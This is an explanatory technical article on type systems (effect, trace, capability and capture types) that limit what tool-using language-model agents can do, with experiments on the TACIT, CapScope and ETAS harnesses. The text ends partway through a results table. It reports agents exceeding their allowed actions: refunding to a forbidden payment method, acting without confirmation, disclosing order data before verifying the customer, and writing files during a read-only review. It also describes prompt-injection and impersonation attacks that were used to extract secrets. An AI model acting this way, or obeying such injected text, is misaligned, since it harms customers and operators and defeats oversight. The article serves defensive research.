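# Typing the action space of tool-using agents with effect and session types

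## What is a tool-using agent's action space, and what would a type for it rule out?

A tool-using agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The model requests an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model continues. Such agents now cancel bookings, issue refunds and change accounts. A sequence of actions can be wrong even when each action is fine on its own, such as when an agent issues a refund the customer never agreed to. Programming-language researchers have long built type systems that describe behaviour as well as data. Effect types record what code may access, and session types and typestate fix the order of its steps. Since 2025, several groups have tried to apply these ideas to agents, to make forbidden sequences impossible rather than merely discouraged by written instructions.

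### The loop and its parts

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt from instructions, the conversation so far and a list of tool definitions, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. After a tool call, the software runs the function, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message, and a single user request can set off hundreds of calls first. The harness is the software around the model that offers tools, checks calls and runs them. The trace is the sequence of calls and results in one run.

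A tool definition has a name, a description and a schema for the arguments, usually in JSON, a text format for named fields and their values. A harness might send the model this definition of a refund tool:

```json
{
  "name": "refund",
  "description": "Pay money back for an order",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string"},
      "amount": {"type": "number"},
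      "payment_method": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount", "payment_method"]
  }
}
```

The model might respond with this call:

```json
{"name": "refund",
 "arguments": {"order_id": "W1042", "amount": 60, "payment_method": "card_7"}}
```

The harness can check mechanically that the arguments fit the schema. A call with the word "sixty" as its amount fails, and so does a call without an order number.

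An agent's action space is the set of tool calls, and sequences of calls, that it can carry out. The available tools determine this set, regardless of the task the user intended. *ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a Codex sub-agent, assigned a read-only code review, called an image-generation tool and saved an unrelated picture outside the repository. The review was not read-only because the sub-agent wrote a file, even though no file in the repository changed.

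### A refund agent with five rules

Consider an agent that handles refunds for a shop. It has tools to look up a customer, read an order, ask the customer to confirm, issue a refund, open and close a support case, and send email. The shop has five rules:

- (a) The agent reads an order or issues a refund only after looking up the customer.
- (b) It issues a refund only immediately after the customer confirms.
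- (c) It refunds only to the original payment method.
- (d) Order data never leaves the company. (The chat with the customer who placed the order counts as inside.)
- (e) The agent closes every case it has opened before it stops.

Rules (a) to (c) are close to real ones in τ-bench, a benchmark in which simulated customers talk to agents that have a shop's or an airline's tools and its written policy. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how agents break them. In one retail task, a customer wanted to return a camera, and the agent read the order and disclosed its details before establishing who was asking, even though a second language model was there to check its behaviour against the policy. In another, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model of 2025, attempted the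 refund even though its prompt included the rule against it. The τ-bench policy also allows refunds to an existing gift card, so rule (c) is stricter. Rule (b) follows the airline policy used in *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026), which requires the agent to list the details and obtain an explicit yes before any change to a booking. The word "immediately" matters because a yes from several steps earlier may have been about something else.

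The argument schema catches none of this. According to *SchemaFill* (2026), a paper on generating tool calls faster, the schema declares the possible fields, their types and which are required, while the model determines the number, order and contents of the calls. Rule (c) concerns contents, but a credit card and a PayPal account are both strings, so the schema accepts either. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tests ordering agents for this gap between structurally valid arguments and correct ones. Rules (a) and (b) concern the order of calls, for which the schema has no field. The same is true of the Model Context Protocol, an open standard through which outside servers offer tools to agents. Each tool's input schema covers the arguments of one call, and the protocol has no session that ties one call to the next.

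Two calls that are each allowed can together break rule (d). An agent that may read orders and send email could read an address in one step and mail it to an outsider ten steps later, and neither call would look wrong on its own. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, raise this objection to permission systems that judge each step alone. An attacker can cause such a leak by prompt injection, which means placing text where the model will read it, to steer it toward actions its operator did not intend. The text can be in the user's own request (direct injection) or in a tool result, such as a note attached to an order (indirect injection).

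### Counting the legal sequences

Rules (a) and (b) alone remove most of the action space. With four tools (look up, read order, confirm, refund), there are 4⁴ = 256 sequences of four calls, if we ignore the arguments and treat each confirmation as a yes. Whether the next call is legal depends on whether the agent has looked up the customer and whether its last call was a confirmation. Before the lookup, the second condition makes no difference, so three states are enough. Each cell below gives the state after a call.

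| State | Look up | Read order | Confirm | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (customer unknown) | Known | illegal | Start | illegal |
| Known (looked up, last call not a confirmation) | Known | Known | Confirmed | illegal |
| Confirmed (looked up, last call a confirmation) | Known | Known | Confirmed | Known |

This is a finite-state machine, so we can count the legal sequences from its transitions. Let S, K and C be the numbers of legal sequences that end in Start, Known and Confirmed. After one more call, these numbers become S, S + 2K + 3C and K + C, respectively. The second is S + 2K + 3C because one legal call leads from Start to Known, two lead from Known back to Known, and three lead from Confirmed to Known.

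| Calls made | Start | Known | Confirmed | Legal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 4 | 1 | 33 | 14 | 48 | 256 |
| 10 | 1 | 42,837 | 18,602 | 61,440 | 1,048,576 |

So 48 of the 256 sequences are legal, or about 19%, and at ten calls the share is below 6%. Refunds account for most of the illegal sequences, since 175 sequences contain a refund and only seven of those are legal. A second refund after the same yes is also illegal, because a refund leads back to Known. With real customers, the machine's transitions must also depend on results, so a confirmation that comes back as "no" leads to Known.

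### What a type promises

A type labels part of a program and fixes which values that part can have and which operations apply to it. Multiplication, for example, accepts two numbers but not a customer record. Before the program runs, a type checker reads its text and rejects operations applied to values of the wrong type. Behavioural types extend this idea from data to actions. In the machine above, a conversation in the state Known would have a type that includes no refund operation, so code that issued a refund in that state would fail to compile, just as code that multiplied a customer record would.

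This is a static check, which examines a program or protocol before it runs and covers every possible run. A runtime check examines one run while it happens. Testing is weaker than a static check because it covers only the runs somebody tried. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, explained that concurrent programs have too many possible execution sequences to test them all. Agents have the same problem. With four tools, ten calls can form more than a million sequences, even ignoring the arguments.

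The promise depends on the checker being sound for the property, which means that every program it accepts has that property. *A Logical Approach to Type Soundness* (Timany, Krebbers and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual theorem behind the traditional slogan "well-typed programs cannot go wrong" applies only to programs that are entirely well typed. This limit matters for agents because they contain a very large untyped component, the language model.

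A sound checker also rejects some harmless programs, because for any realistic programming language no checker can decide exactly which programs misbehave. It may reject a program because an unconfirmed refund sits in a branch that no run ever reaches. Language designers often compromise by leaving some checks to run time. *Safety and Soundness*, a chapter of a Brown University textbook, calls a language "statically safe" if it makes as many checks as possible beforehand and leaves only the undecidable ones to run time.

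### Safety and liveness

Lamport's 1977 paper also distinguished two kinds of property that need different proofs. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually does. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formalized the distinction, treating a property P as a set of executions. An execution is an infinite sequence of states, and a run that ends is treated as repeating its last state forever.

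P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. Rule (b) is a safety property because once the agent has issued a refund without confirmation, nothing that happens later, even a confirmation, can make the trace legal.

A property P is a liveness property if every finite beginning of an execution has some continuation that puts the whole execution in P. Rule (e) is a liveness property if it means that the agent must eventually close every case it opens. If a case is still open after forty calls, the agent has not yet broken the rule, since the forty-first call may close it.

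A guard that watches the run can therefore enforce (b) by refusing one call, but for (e) there is no call to refuse. The words "before it stops" add a safety requirement to (e), that the agent must not stop while a case is open. The harness can enforce this requirement by refusing to end the run, but the model may then keep reading orders until the budget is gone. Such mixtures are normal, because Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

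### A model is not a program one can check

A type checker can examine the harness and the tools because they are programs. A language model also runs as code, but nobody can predict its calls from that code, which does the same arithmetic in every conversation. The calls depend on billions of learned numbers and on text that arrives during the run, some of it from strangers. Kamath and colleagues' formal description of an agent gives the model the type Σ⁺ → Σ⁺, a function from non-empty strings to non-empty strings. This type is correct, but it rules out none of the shop's 256 sequences, because they all consist of strings. A sound checker that examined the bare loop (ask the model, run whatever it requests) would have to assume that any available call might come next. It would find the 208 illegal sequences among the possible runs and reject the harness. Sikaroudi concludes that the model's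 side of the protocol needs to be enforced at run time.

That is a little too strong, because some agents write code. They respond with a short program instead of single calls, and a compiler can examine the whole program before it runs. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes an agent that compiles bibliographies and may write only entries that come from DBLP, a database of computer-science papers. The agent's program can search, sort and filter freely. A program that tries to write a made-up entry fails the type check, and the model receives the error and tries again. Types that track order would accept a program for the refund agent that looks up the customer, asks for confirmation and refunds only on a yes, but would reject the same program without the question. The check covers every run of that program, but each new program the model writes needs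 its own check.

A type can also be enforced at the interface, by limiting which tools the model sees. Sikaroudi's Concordat, a Python library, tracks the state of a finite-state protocol during the conversation and on each turn shows the model only the tools that are legal in that state. The refund tool would then appear only in the state Confirmed. Concordat doesn't check the model itself, but the protocol is small and finite, and Concordat checks it in advance for problems such as states from which no permitted ending is reachable.

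Finally, the harness can check calls as they arrive. Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, runs a proposed call only if the trace would still satisfy the specification with that call added. Such a check can use facts that exist only at run time, such as which card was used to pay for the order, so it can enforce rule (c). It covers only one run, up to the current call. If the model ends the conversation while the specification still requires a call, such as one to close a case, Agent-C records that the run ended in error, and the case stays open.

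## How do effect types limit what an action may touch?

An ordinary type describes the value that an expression returns. An effect system adds a description of what the expression may do on the way, such as read a file or charge a card. Java has a small one: a method's `throws` clause lists the exceptions that a call to the method may raise. Gordon (2018), in *Polymorphic Iterable Sequential Effect Systems*, gives the general form of the judgement, which for sets of effects is

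Γ ⊢ e : T | E

Given the types of the variables listed in Γ, expression e returns a value of type T and has no effects outside the set E. For the refund agent, the tools might have these types, with the effect of a call after the bar:

```
lookup     : Email → Customer                    | {crm}
read_order : OrderId → Order                     | {orders}
confirm    : Text → Bool                         | {chat}
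refund     : OrderId, Amount, Method → Receipt   | {pay}
send_email : Address, Text → Unit                | {mail}
```

From these the checker works out the effect of a whole program, one expression at a time.

| Expression | Effect set |
|---|---|
| Constant or variable | ∅ |
| e₁ followed by e₂ | E₁ ∪ E₂ |
| if e then e₁ else e₂ | E ∪ E₁ ∪ E₂ |
| Definition of a function | ∅ (the function's type stores the effect of its body) |
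| Call f(a) | effect of f ∪ effect of a ∪ the stored effect |

The effect of a branch includes the effects of both alternatives because the checker can't determine which one will run. Defining a function doesn't run its body, so the body's effect stays latent until the function is called.

Two refinements make the rules usable. Subeffecting lets a program with a small effect set be used wherever a larger set is allowed. Effect polymorphism lets a type contain a variable for an unknown effect. For example, a function `for_each(items, f)` has whatever effect f has, so its type gives f and the loop the same effect ε, where ε can be any effect. Without the variable, `for_each` would need a type that covers every possible f, and a loop that adds up prices would be typed as if it could issue refunds.

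### Two programs under rule (d)

Rule (d) forbids order data to leave the company. A simple way to enforce it is to give every program that reads orders the upper bound {crm, orders, chat, pay}, which leaves out mail. Here are two programs the model might write:

```
def settle(email, id):
    lookup(email)
    order = read_order(id)
    if confirm("Refund " + order.total + "?"):
        refund(id, order.total, order.paid_with)

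def share(email, id, partner):
    lookup(email)
    order = read_order(id)
    send_email(partner, order.address)
```

In `settle`, the lookup adds crm to the effect set, the read adds orders, the condition adds chat, and the branch adds pay. The resulting set equals the bound, so the checker accepts the program. The effect set of `share` is {crm, orders, mail}, and the checker rejects it before any line runs.

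The set of things an action may touch can also be empty. Zhou and colleagues describe a calculator agent in Haskell whose code must have the type Int. Any Haskell function that performs input or output has a type marked IO, and so does every expression that uses the function, so code of type Int can't touch a file or the network.

Effect sets can enforce rule (d) only coarsely, though. A program that reads an order and then emails a fixed "Thank you" has the same effect set as `share`, so the checker rejects it too. The set records that both effects happen, but not whether data flows from one to the other. The model also carries data between programs. It could run one program that returns the address, then write a second that includes the address as plain text and has the effect set {mail}. To stop this, the harness has to check the union of all effects in the conversation, so once a program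 has read an order, no later program may send mail.

### Keeping the order of effects

A program that refunds first and then looks up the customer has the same effect set as one that does both in the correct order. Union ignores order, so no effect set can express rule (a). Gordon calls effect systems that ignore order "commutative" and those that track it "sequential".

Skalka, Smith and Van Horn (2008), in *Types and trace effects of higher order programs*, replaced the set with a description of the event sequences a program can produce. Such a description, a history effect, has the grammar

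H ::= ε | ev[i] | (H ; H) | (H | H) | μh.H | h

Here ε means no event, ev[i] means event i, the semicolon means sequence, the bar inside brackets means choice, and μh.H means recursion, which covers loops. If l, r, c and f stand for lookup, read order, confirm and refund, `settle` has the effect l ; r ; c ; (f | ε), which describes the traces lrcf and lrc. An inference algorithm derives these effects from the program conservatively, so they include every trace the program can produce and perhaps some it can't. A model checker, which explores all the behaviours of a finite description, then compares the effects with the policy.

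For rule (a), the policy is also a set of traces. It contains the traces in which no r or f comes before the first l:

P = c\*(ε | lΣ\*), where Σ = {l, r, c, f} and \* means any number of repetitions

In ETAS, the effect-typed language for agents, Tan and colleagues state the check as

Pref(L(A)) ⊆ L(P)

L(A) is the set of traces that the program's effect A describes, and Pref adds all their beginnings, because a run may crash or loop partway. The beginnings of `settle`'s traces are ε, l, lr, lrc and lrcf, all of which are in P. If the program read the order first, its traces would begin with r, which is not in P, and the check would fail.

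Loops can produce infinitely many traces, so the ETAS compiler turns P into a finite-state machine and computes which states the program can reach instead of checking each trace. If none of these is an error state, the compiler accepts the program. If all are, it rejects the program. If only some are, it accepts the program but leaves a runtime monitor in place. This happens, for example, when a program looks up the customer in only one of two branches before reading the order. Tan and colleagues tested the checks on six small programs, and the compiler accepted the two valid ones and rejected the four faulty ones. This shows that the compiler follows its own rules on hand-made cases, but not that it can handle whatever a model writes.

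Rule (b) is harder to enforce. A policy of the same kind, (l | r | c | cf)\*, can express its order by requiring every f to directly follow a c. But the trace records only that the program asked, not what the answer was. In ETAS an ordinary `if` tests the answer, so a program that asks, ignores a "no" and refunds anyway would still pass. To prevent this, the language would have to record the "yes" as a separate event.

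Gordon found an algebra that these systems share, the effect quantale. It consists of a set of effects with an operation ⊔ for branching, an operation ▷ for sequencing and an empty effect I. An effect x is a subeffect of y, written x ⊑ y, when x ⊔ y = y. Sequencing is associative and distributes over branching on both sides. If both branches of a conditional end with the same call, a programmer can therefore move that call after the conditional without changing the effect. For plain effect sets, ⊔ and ▷ are both union. For sets of traces, ⊔ is union and ▷ joins each trace in the first set to each trace in the second.

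Either operation may be undefined for some pairs of effects, and an undefined result is a type error. This suits rule (e), that the agent closes every case it opens. Gordon's effects for locks are pairs of the locks that code needs at its start and those it holds at its end. If we treat an open case as a lock, opening a case has the effect (∅, {case}), closing it has the effect ({case}, ∅), and doing both in sequence has the effect (∅, ∅). A harness that accepts only programs with the effect (∅, ∅) rejects any program that finishes with a case open. If one branch closes the case and the other does not, the branches have no ⊔ and the program fails to type-check. A loop that opens a new case on each round and closes none also fails. Gordon's proofs cover only safety properties, and a program that opens a case and then loops forever still passes.

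Automatic tools for trace effects are still limited to small programs. *Abstract Interpretation of Temporal Safety Effects of Higher Order Programs* (Nicola, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents evDrift, which verified 21 of 23 benchmark programs, three more than the best earlier tool. One benchmark is an auction that refunds the losing bidders. evDrift proved in 2.7 seconds that refunds happen only after the auction closes and that there are always fewer refunds than bids. One earlier tool took 18.6 seconds, and three others failed.

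### Handlers

So far each call has had one fixed meaning. Algebraic effects separate the request from its meaning. As van der Rest, Reinders and Bach Poulsen (2022), in *Handling Higher-Order Effects*, explain, programmers declare their own operations and define what these do in separate effect handlers. (Operations that take whole computations as arguments, such as "try this and recover if it fails", don't fit the scheme directly.) When a program requests an operation, control passes to the handler, which can resume the program with a result or end it. A handler for refunds might look like this:

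```
handler ShopPolicy:
    refund(id, amount, method):
        if method != original_method(id):
            finish "refused"
        if amount > 500 and not ask_manager(id, amount):
            finish "refused"
        log(id, amount)
        resume pay_out(id, amount, method)
```

The first test enforces rule (c), the second brings in a person, and the last two lines log the refund and carry it out. The program that requested the refund doesn't contain any of this code.

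*Composable Effect Handling for Programming LLM-integrated Scripts* (Wang, 2025) aims for modularity and speed rather than safety. Wang's Python scripts treat model calls, logging and waiting as abstract operations, and a stack of handlers determines what each operation does. The topmost handler that supports an operation runs it and may pass a further request to the handlers below. A developer can change the stack to run the same script against a real model, replay recorded answers for a test, or send many model calls at once. On three number puzzles, the parallel handlers cut the running time from roughly 410–465 seconds to 34–37. A policy handler would fit into the same stack, but Wang didn't build one. Python also doesn't check in advance that every operation has a handler.

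Handlers also change the effect type. If a program has effects E, and a handler handles the operations H and has effects Eₕ of its own, the result has the effects (E \ H) ∪ Eₕ. A test handler that returns a fake receipt for each refund removes `pay` from the type. Tan and colleagues noticed that an unconfirmed refund would then look harmless in a dry run. ETAS therefore keeps a second record of every request in order, including those handlers intercept, and checks the policy against that record.

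McCann (2026), in *Effect-Transparent Governance for AI Workflow Architectures*, studies a wrapper G that turns any handler h into a governed handler G(h). For each request, G(h) first checks trust and permission. If the checks pass, it calls h, records what happened and returns h's result. If a check fails, G(h) loops forever without output. McCann proves two main theorems in the proof assistant Rocq. First, for every program and every handler, no input or output happens in the governed run unless a check has approved it. Second, if all checks pass, the governed run produces the same external actions, in the same order, and the same result as the run without the wrapper. McCann's *Algebraic Semantics of Governed Execution* (2026) adds effect sets to the model and proves that a program with the empty set can emit only log messages.

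The first theorem establishes only that no request can bypass the wrapper. It holds even if the checks approve everything, so it does not show that the wrapper enforces the shop's rules. It also assumes that the runtime implements G faithfully. McCann tested this assumption with more than 70,000 random sequences of requests and found no disagreement. A practical harness would refuse a request by returning an error to the model rather than looping forever.

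### Permissions with conditions on arguments

Effect labels also work for agents that make single calls and write no programs. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) label each tool pure, read, write or destructive, where a destructive action is one that cannot be undone. Refunds and emails are both destructive, and the agent must get the user's confirmation before either. By replaying a small model's traces on one test set against the labels, they counted 94 times that the model deleted something or sent a message without confirmation, with no human or second model as judge. A compiler derives a function's effect from its body, but a remote tool's effect is whatever someone declares it to be. The Model Context Protocol has similar labels and treats them as hints.

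One label for all refunds can't express rule (c), which depends on the card. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, a harness for coding agents that pairs the label with a condition. A permission Cap[e, φ] combines an effect type e (read, write or execute) with a predicate φ on the arguments. It covers a call to tool t with arguments a if t has the effect e and φ(a) is true. For the shop, Cap[pay, order_id = "W1042" and payment_method = "card_7"] would enforce rule (c) for one order, provided that the harness, not the model, fills in the card. Cap[mail, recipient is staff] would enforce rule (d) for email without banning all mail.

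CapScope sets permissions before the agent reads any text an attacker could have written. A separate model call receives only the user's request and the names of the project's files, and proposes the permissions the task will need. Ordinary code validates the proposal and freezes it as a ceiling. When the main agent delegates a subtask, the harness gives the sub-agent only the requested permissions that fall within the ceiling. Each tool call runs only if the calling agent's own permissions cover it; otherwise, the model receives a refusal.

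Bouras and colleagues tested this on five small Python repairs, using one agent to coordinate and three to run tests, edit code and verify the result. They placed a malicious instruction in one of five places, such as a README file or the test output, and ran each combination three times under four sets of permissions. All runs used Qwen3.5-flash.

| Permissions | Attack carried out | Repair completed | Mean time |
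|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| One fixed policy for all tasks | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy per task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope, separate for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

A policy for the whole task must allow source code edits because the repair needs them, so the agent that reads the poisoned test output can make them too. CapScope doesn't give that agent permission to edit the source code. The model still proposed the malicious action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, and the harness allowed it in three. In those three runs, either a permission was broader than the subtask needed or the injected text had influenced which permissions the main agent requested. CapScope also took more time, in part because the model often repeated a call after a refusal. These results come from five small repairs and one model,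 so they are weak evidence for larger tasks, where the initial proposal would more often omit something necessary.

The predicate covers one call at a time, so it can't express the order that rules (a) and (b) require or catch a leak that combines two permitted calls. If the shop's agent must email couriers as well as staff, rule (d) is no longer guaranteed.

### Object capabilities

In CapScope the model names a resource with a string, and the harness looks up whether that agent may use it. An object capability does away with the lookup. It is a program value that both identifies a resource and carries the right to use it, an idea that Bouras and colleagues trace to Dennis and Van Horn in 1966. Code that doesn't hold the value has no way to name the resource. The refund program would receive its tools as arguments:

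```
def settle(order, confirm, refund_order):
    if confirm("Refund " + order.total + "?"):
        refund_order(order.total)
```

The harness creates `refund_order` with the order number and the original card already filled in. Rule (c) then holds because the program can't express a refund to another card. The program also can't send email because it has no function for that. The harness could also have `confirm` return the refund function only when the answer is yes. Then no code could issue a refund without a yes, although it could call the function twice.

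This works only in a language where programs have no other way to reach the tools. An ordinary Python program can import a mail library instead of using the capabilities passed to it as arguments. A capability can also remain available after it is needed, if one program stores `refund_order` and a later program finds it. Effect types would show the later refund in that program's type, which bare capabilities do not. Odersky and colleagues combine the two approaches with capture checking, in which the Scala compiler uses types to track which capabilities a value retains.

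## Can a compiler keep agent-written code within its permissions?

When an agent makes tool calls one at a time, the harness can't determine where the text of an email came from, because a string carries no record of its source. When the agent writes a program instead, the code shows where its values go. In `share`, the program that emailed an order's address to a partner, `order.address` appears inside the call to `send_email`, so a compiler can detect the flow before the program runs.

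Checking the whole program before running it also prevents half-finished work. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that must subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new balance. Its code subtracts the 50 and then returns a sentence where the program expects a number. In a language that finds type errors only at run time, the code would change the balance before reaching the error. The Scala compiler rejects the whole snippet, so the balance stays at 100.

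Odersky and colleagues built TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types), a harness that gives agents this kind of check. It is a Model Context Protocol server, so existing agents can connect to it unchanged. The agent sends a snippet of Scala as the argument of an ordinary tool call. The Scala 3 compiler checks the snippet, and if it passes, an interactive session runs it and returns the output. The session can keep variables between snippets. The check doesn't cover actions the agent takes through other tools, so in the README of lampepfl's *TACIT*, the project's code repository, the developers recommend that users disable the agent's built-in shell, file and web tools.

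### Capture sets

An ordinary function type doesn't show which capabilities (values that grant access to a resource) the function holds. Capture checking adds them to the type as a capture set. If `mail` is the capability to send email, the function

```scala
(s: String) => mail.send("partner@example.com", s)
```

has the type `String ->{mail} Unit`, where `Unit` means that it returns nothing of interest. Scala distinguishes three kinds of arrow:

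| Type | Capabilities the function may hold |
|---|---|
| `A ->{mail} B` | `mail` and no other |
| `A -> B` | none (a pure function) |
| `A => B` | any |

A function can be used wherever the expected type allows all the capabilities it captures, so a pure function, which captures none, can be used everywhere. Anything built from a capability also captures it. For example, a logger that writes to the file `out` has the type `Logger^{out}`, and a function that uses the logger captures the logger. The compiler infers most of these sets, so the model rarely has to write them.

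The important case is a function with an empty capability set, which is pure. A library can require a pure function at one point in a program and leave the rest of the program free to read files and send email. Odersky and colleagues call this local purity, and TACIT's protection of secrets depends on it.

### The Classified wrapper

TACIT puts sensitive data in a wrapper, which in outline looks like this:

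```scala
class Classified[T]:
  def map[U](f: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

The agent has no method that takes the value out. It can only pass a function to `map`, which applies the function to the hidden value and wraps the result again. The thin arrow means the function must be pure.

Suppose the shop's `readOrder` returns a `Classified[Order]`. The compiler accepts this program:

```scala
val order = readOrder("W1042")
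val reply = order.map(o => s"Your refund is ${o.total}.")
println(reply)
```

The function inside `map` reads a number and builds a string. It captures nothing, so its type is `Order -> String`, and `reply` is a `Classified[String]`. The compiler rejects the next program:

```scala
val order = readOrder("W1042")
order.map(o => mail.send("partner@example.com", o.address))
```

Here the function uses `mail`, so its type is `Order ->{mail} Unit`. `map` accepts only functions with an empty capture set, so the compiler rejects this one. Extracting the address first doesn't help, because `order.map(o => o.address)` is a `Classified[String]` and `mail.send` takes a plain `String`. Agents made similar attempts in Odersky and colleagues' test runs. One wrote code to print a GitHub key inside `map`, and the compiler rejected it because printing also needs a capability.

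This enforces rule (d), that order data never leaves the company, more precisely than an effect set can. A program that reads an order and then emails a fixed "Thank you" now compiles, since the email isn't inside `map`. The model also can't carry an address from one program into the next, because it never sees the address. This matters even without an attacker, because if another company hosts the model, a plain order would leave the shop as soon as the tool result reached the model.

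The customer still has to see the reply, so TACIT has two output channels. `println` writes to a normal channel, which goes back to the model, and to a secure channel, which only the user's terminal shows. For a wrapped value, the normal channel carries the text `Classified(****)` and the secure channel carries the content. If the model's code evaluates `reply.map(_.length)` in a later turn, the user sees the number and the model again receives only asterisks. This design relies on the person at the terminal being allowed to see the data. In the shop that person could be an impostor, so the agent still has to follow rule (a) and look up the customer first.

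Pure functions can count, search and reformat, but they can't summarize a complaint, so TACIT offers a second, trusted model, which typically runs on the user's own machine. The function `chat` accepts a `Classified[String]` and returns another one. An instruction hidden in the complaint could distort the summary, but the second model has no tools, and its answer stays inside `Classified`. The compiler can't check that the service behind `chat` discards the text it receives, so whoever sets up the harness has to ensure that.

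Other leaks need no capability. A pure function could run longer when the secret begins with a certain letter, and an agent that timed it would learn something about the secret. Odersky and colleagues exclude timing channels from their guarantee, along with leaks through whether a program terminates. A function could also leak information by throwing an exception only for some secrets. TACIT handles this at run time by catching exceptions and turning them into failure values, which it can wrap like other data.

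The wrapper also blocks useful work unless the library has a function for it. A refund is an effect, so the agent can't issue one inside `map`, and outside `map` it can't read the amount. The shop's library would need a refund function that accepts a wrapped amount, and a similar function for every other place where order data is allowed to go.

### Permissions that end with a block

To keep a later program from using a stored capability, TACIT grants each one only for the duration of a block. The function that grants access to files has roughly this signature:

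```scala
def requestFileSystem[T](root: String)(block: FileSystem^ => T): T
```

It creates a file-system capability, passes it to the block and returns the block's result. An agent might try to smuggle the capability out inside a function:

```scala
val later = requestFileSystem("/data") { fs =>
  () => fs.access("secret.txt").read()
}
```

The block returns a function of type `() ->{fs} String`. The result type T can't mention `fs`, which doesn't exist outside the block, so no T fits and the compiler rejects the program. The shop could grant refunds the same way, one order at a time. Opening such a block requires a capability, so the agent can't open one inside `map` to get around the wrapper.

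The compiler doesn't know which path a string will contain, so the library checks at run time that every file lies under the chosen directory. It also checks network hosts and external commands against lists of permitted names. An external program runs outside Scala and its types, so once the agent starts one, the protection depends on which commands the list permits. Odersky and colleagues advise permitting only specific, safe commands and adding a sandbox, which confines the whole process at the level of the operating system. A sandbox can't replace the types, because it would still let the agent read a permitted file and leak its contents to the model's provider through a permitted server.

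### Safe mode and the trusted library

These checks work only if the types are accurate. Ordinary Scala has casts, which let a programmer declare that a function holding `mail` is pure, and reflection, which finds and calls methods by name at run time. *Safe Mode*, a page of Scala's documentation, describes a subset of the language without such features, meant for agent-written and other unreviewed code. A program in safe mode can call only libraries that were compiled in safe mode or are marked `@assumeSafe`. VirtusLab's *safe scala an introduction* points out that agents can't use that mark in their own code, since they could then approve their own code.

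Someone must therefore verify the marked code by hand or by proof. TACIT's reusable part has about 1,000 lines, and each new set of tools adds a few hundred more. If the shop's developers forgot to require a capability for sending email, the rejected program above would compile.

The language features are also new. Scala's documentation calls capture checking "still highly experimental and unstable". The lampepfl README describes a stopgap for safe mode, a validator that searches the agent's code for forbidden text patterns. This is weaker than a type check because programmers can write the same operation in many ways. The core of capture checking has machine-checked soundness proofs, but there is still no proof that safe mode provides what TACIT needs.

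### Secrets under attack

To test the protection, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a small software project with a directory of API keys, a database and confidential documents. They combined 12 user tasks with 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials. In another 11 trials, the user was malicious. Five of these users asked for secrets outright, and six impersonated someone with authority, such as an administrator in an emergency. Each model went through all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets wrapped and once with them as plain strings. The table gives the share of trials in which no secret appeared in the agent's output.

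| Model | Trials | Wrapped | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 with injections | 100% | 100% |
| | 11 with a malicious user | 100% | 81.8% |
| | All 131 | 100% | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 with injections | 100% | 97.5% |
| | 11 with a malicious user | 100% | 27.3% |
| | All 131 | 100% | 91.6% |

A sound checker should score perfectly, so the first column mainly confirms that the implementation works and that the researchers wrapped the right files. The injections were a mild test, since even without types Sonnet resisted all 120 and MiniMax resisted 117. Types made the clearest difference against malicious users, who got secrets from an unprotected MiniMax in eight of 11 trials.

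The wrapper didn't stop the agents from working. With wrapped secrets, Sonnet answered correctly in 99.2% of the 120 trials with user tasks, compared with 83.3% with plain strings. MiniMax scored 90.0% with wrapped secrets and 88.3% with plain strings. Sonnet's lower score with plain strings may be an artefact, because the model often ran out of turns or time and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

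A second test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in the data an agent reads while it handles banking, office, Slack and travel tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high, one attack succeeded in 1,926 trials. A user had asked the agent to book a certain hotel, and the attacker had placed a recommendation for a different hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the correct hotel but quoted the reviews in full, and AgentDojo counts any mention of the attacker's hotel as a success. Odersky and colleagues attribute the result to the scoring, because their policy allows public reviews to reach the user. Their explanation is fair, but the user still read the attacker's advertisement, and a type system can't block a flow that the policy permits. The researchers give no AgentDojo results without the types, so it's unclear how many of these attacks the models would have resisted anyway.

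### The cost of writing Scala

Models are trained on much less Scala with capture checking than JSON or Python, so requiring it might make agents perform worse. Odersky and colleagues compared TACIT with ordinary tool calls on τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, and on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software issues from GitHub. The cells show the percentage of tasks solved, first with tool calls and then with Scala.

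| Model | τ²-bench airline | τ²-bench retail | SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8 → 45.2 | 53.3 → 57.0 | not tested |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4 → 61.0 | 75.1 → 77.5 | 43.3 → 41.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8 → 58.6 | 74.6 → 75.5 | not tested |

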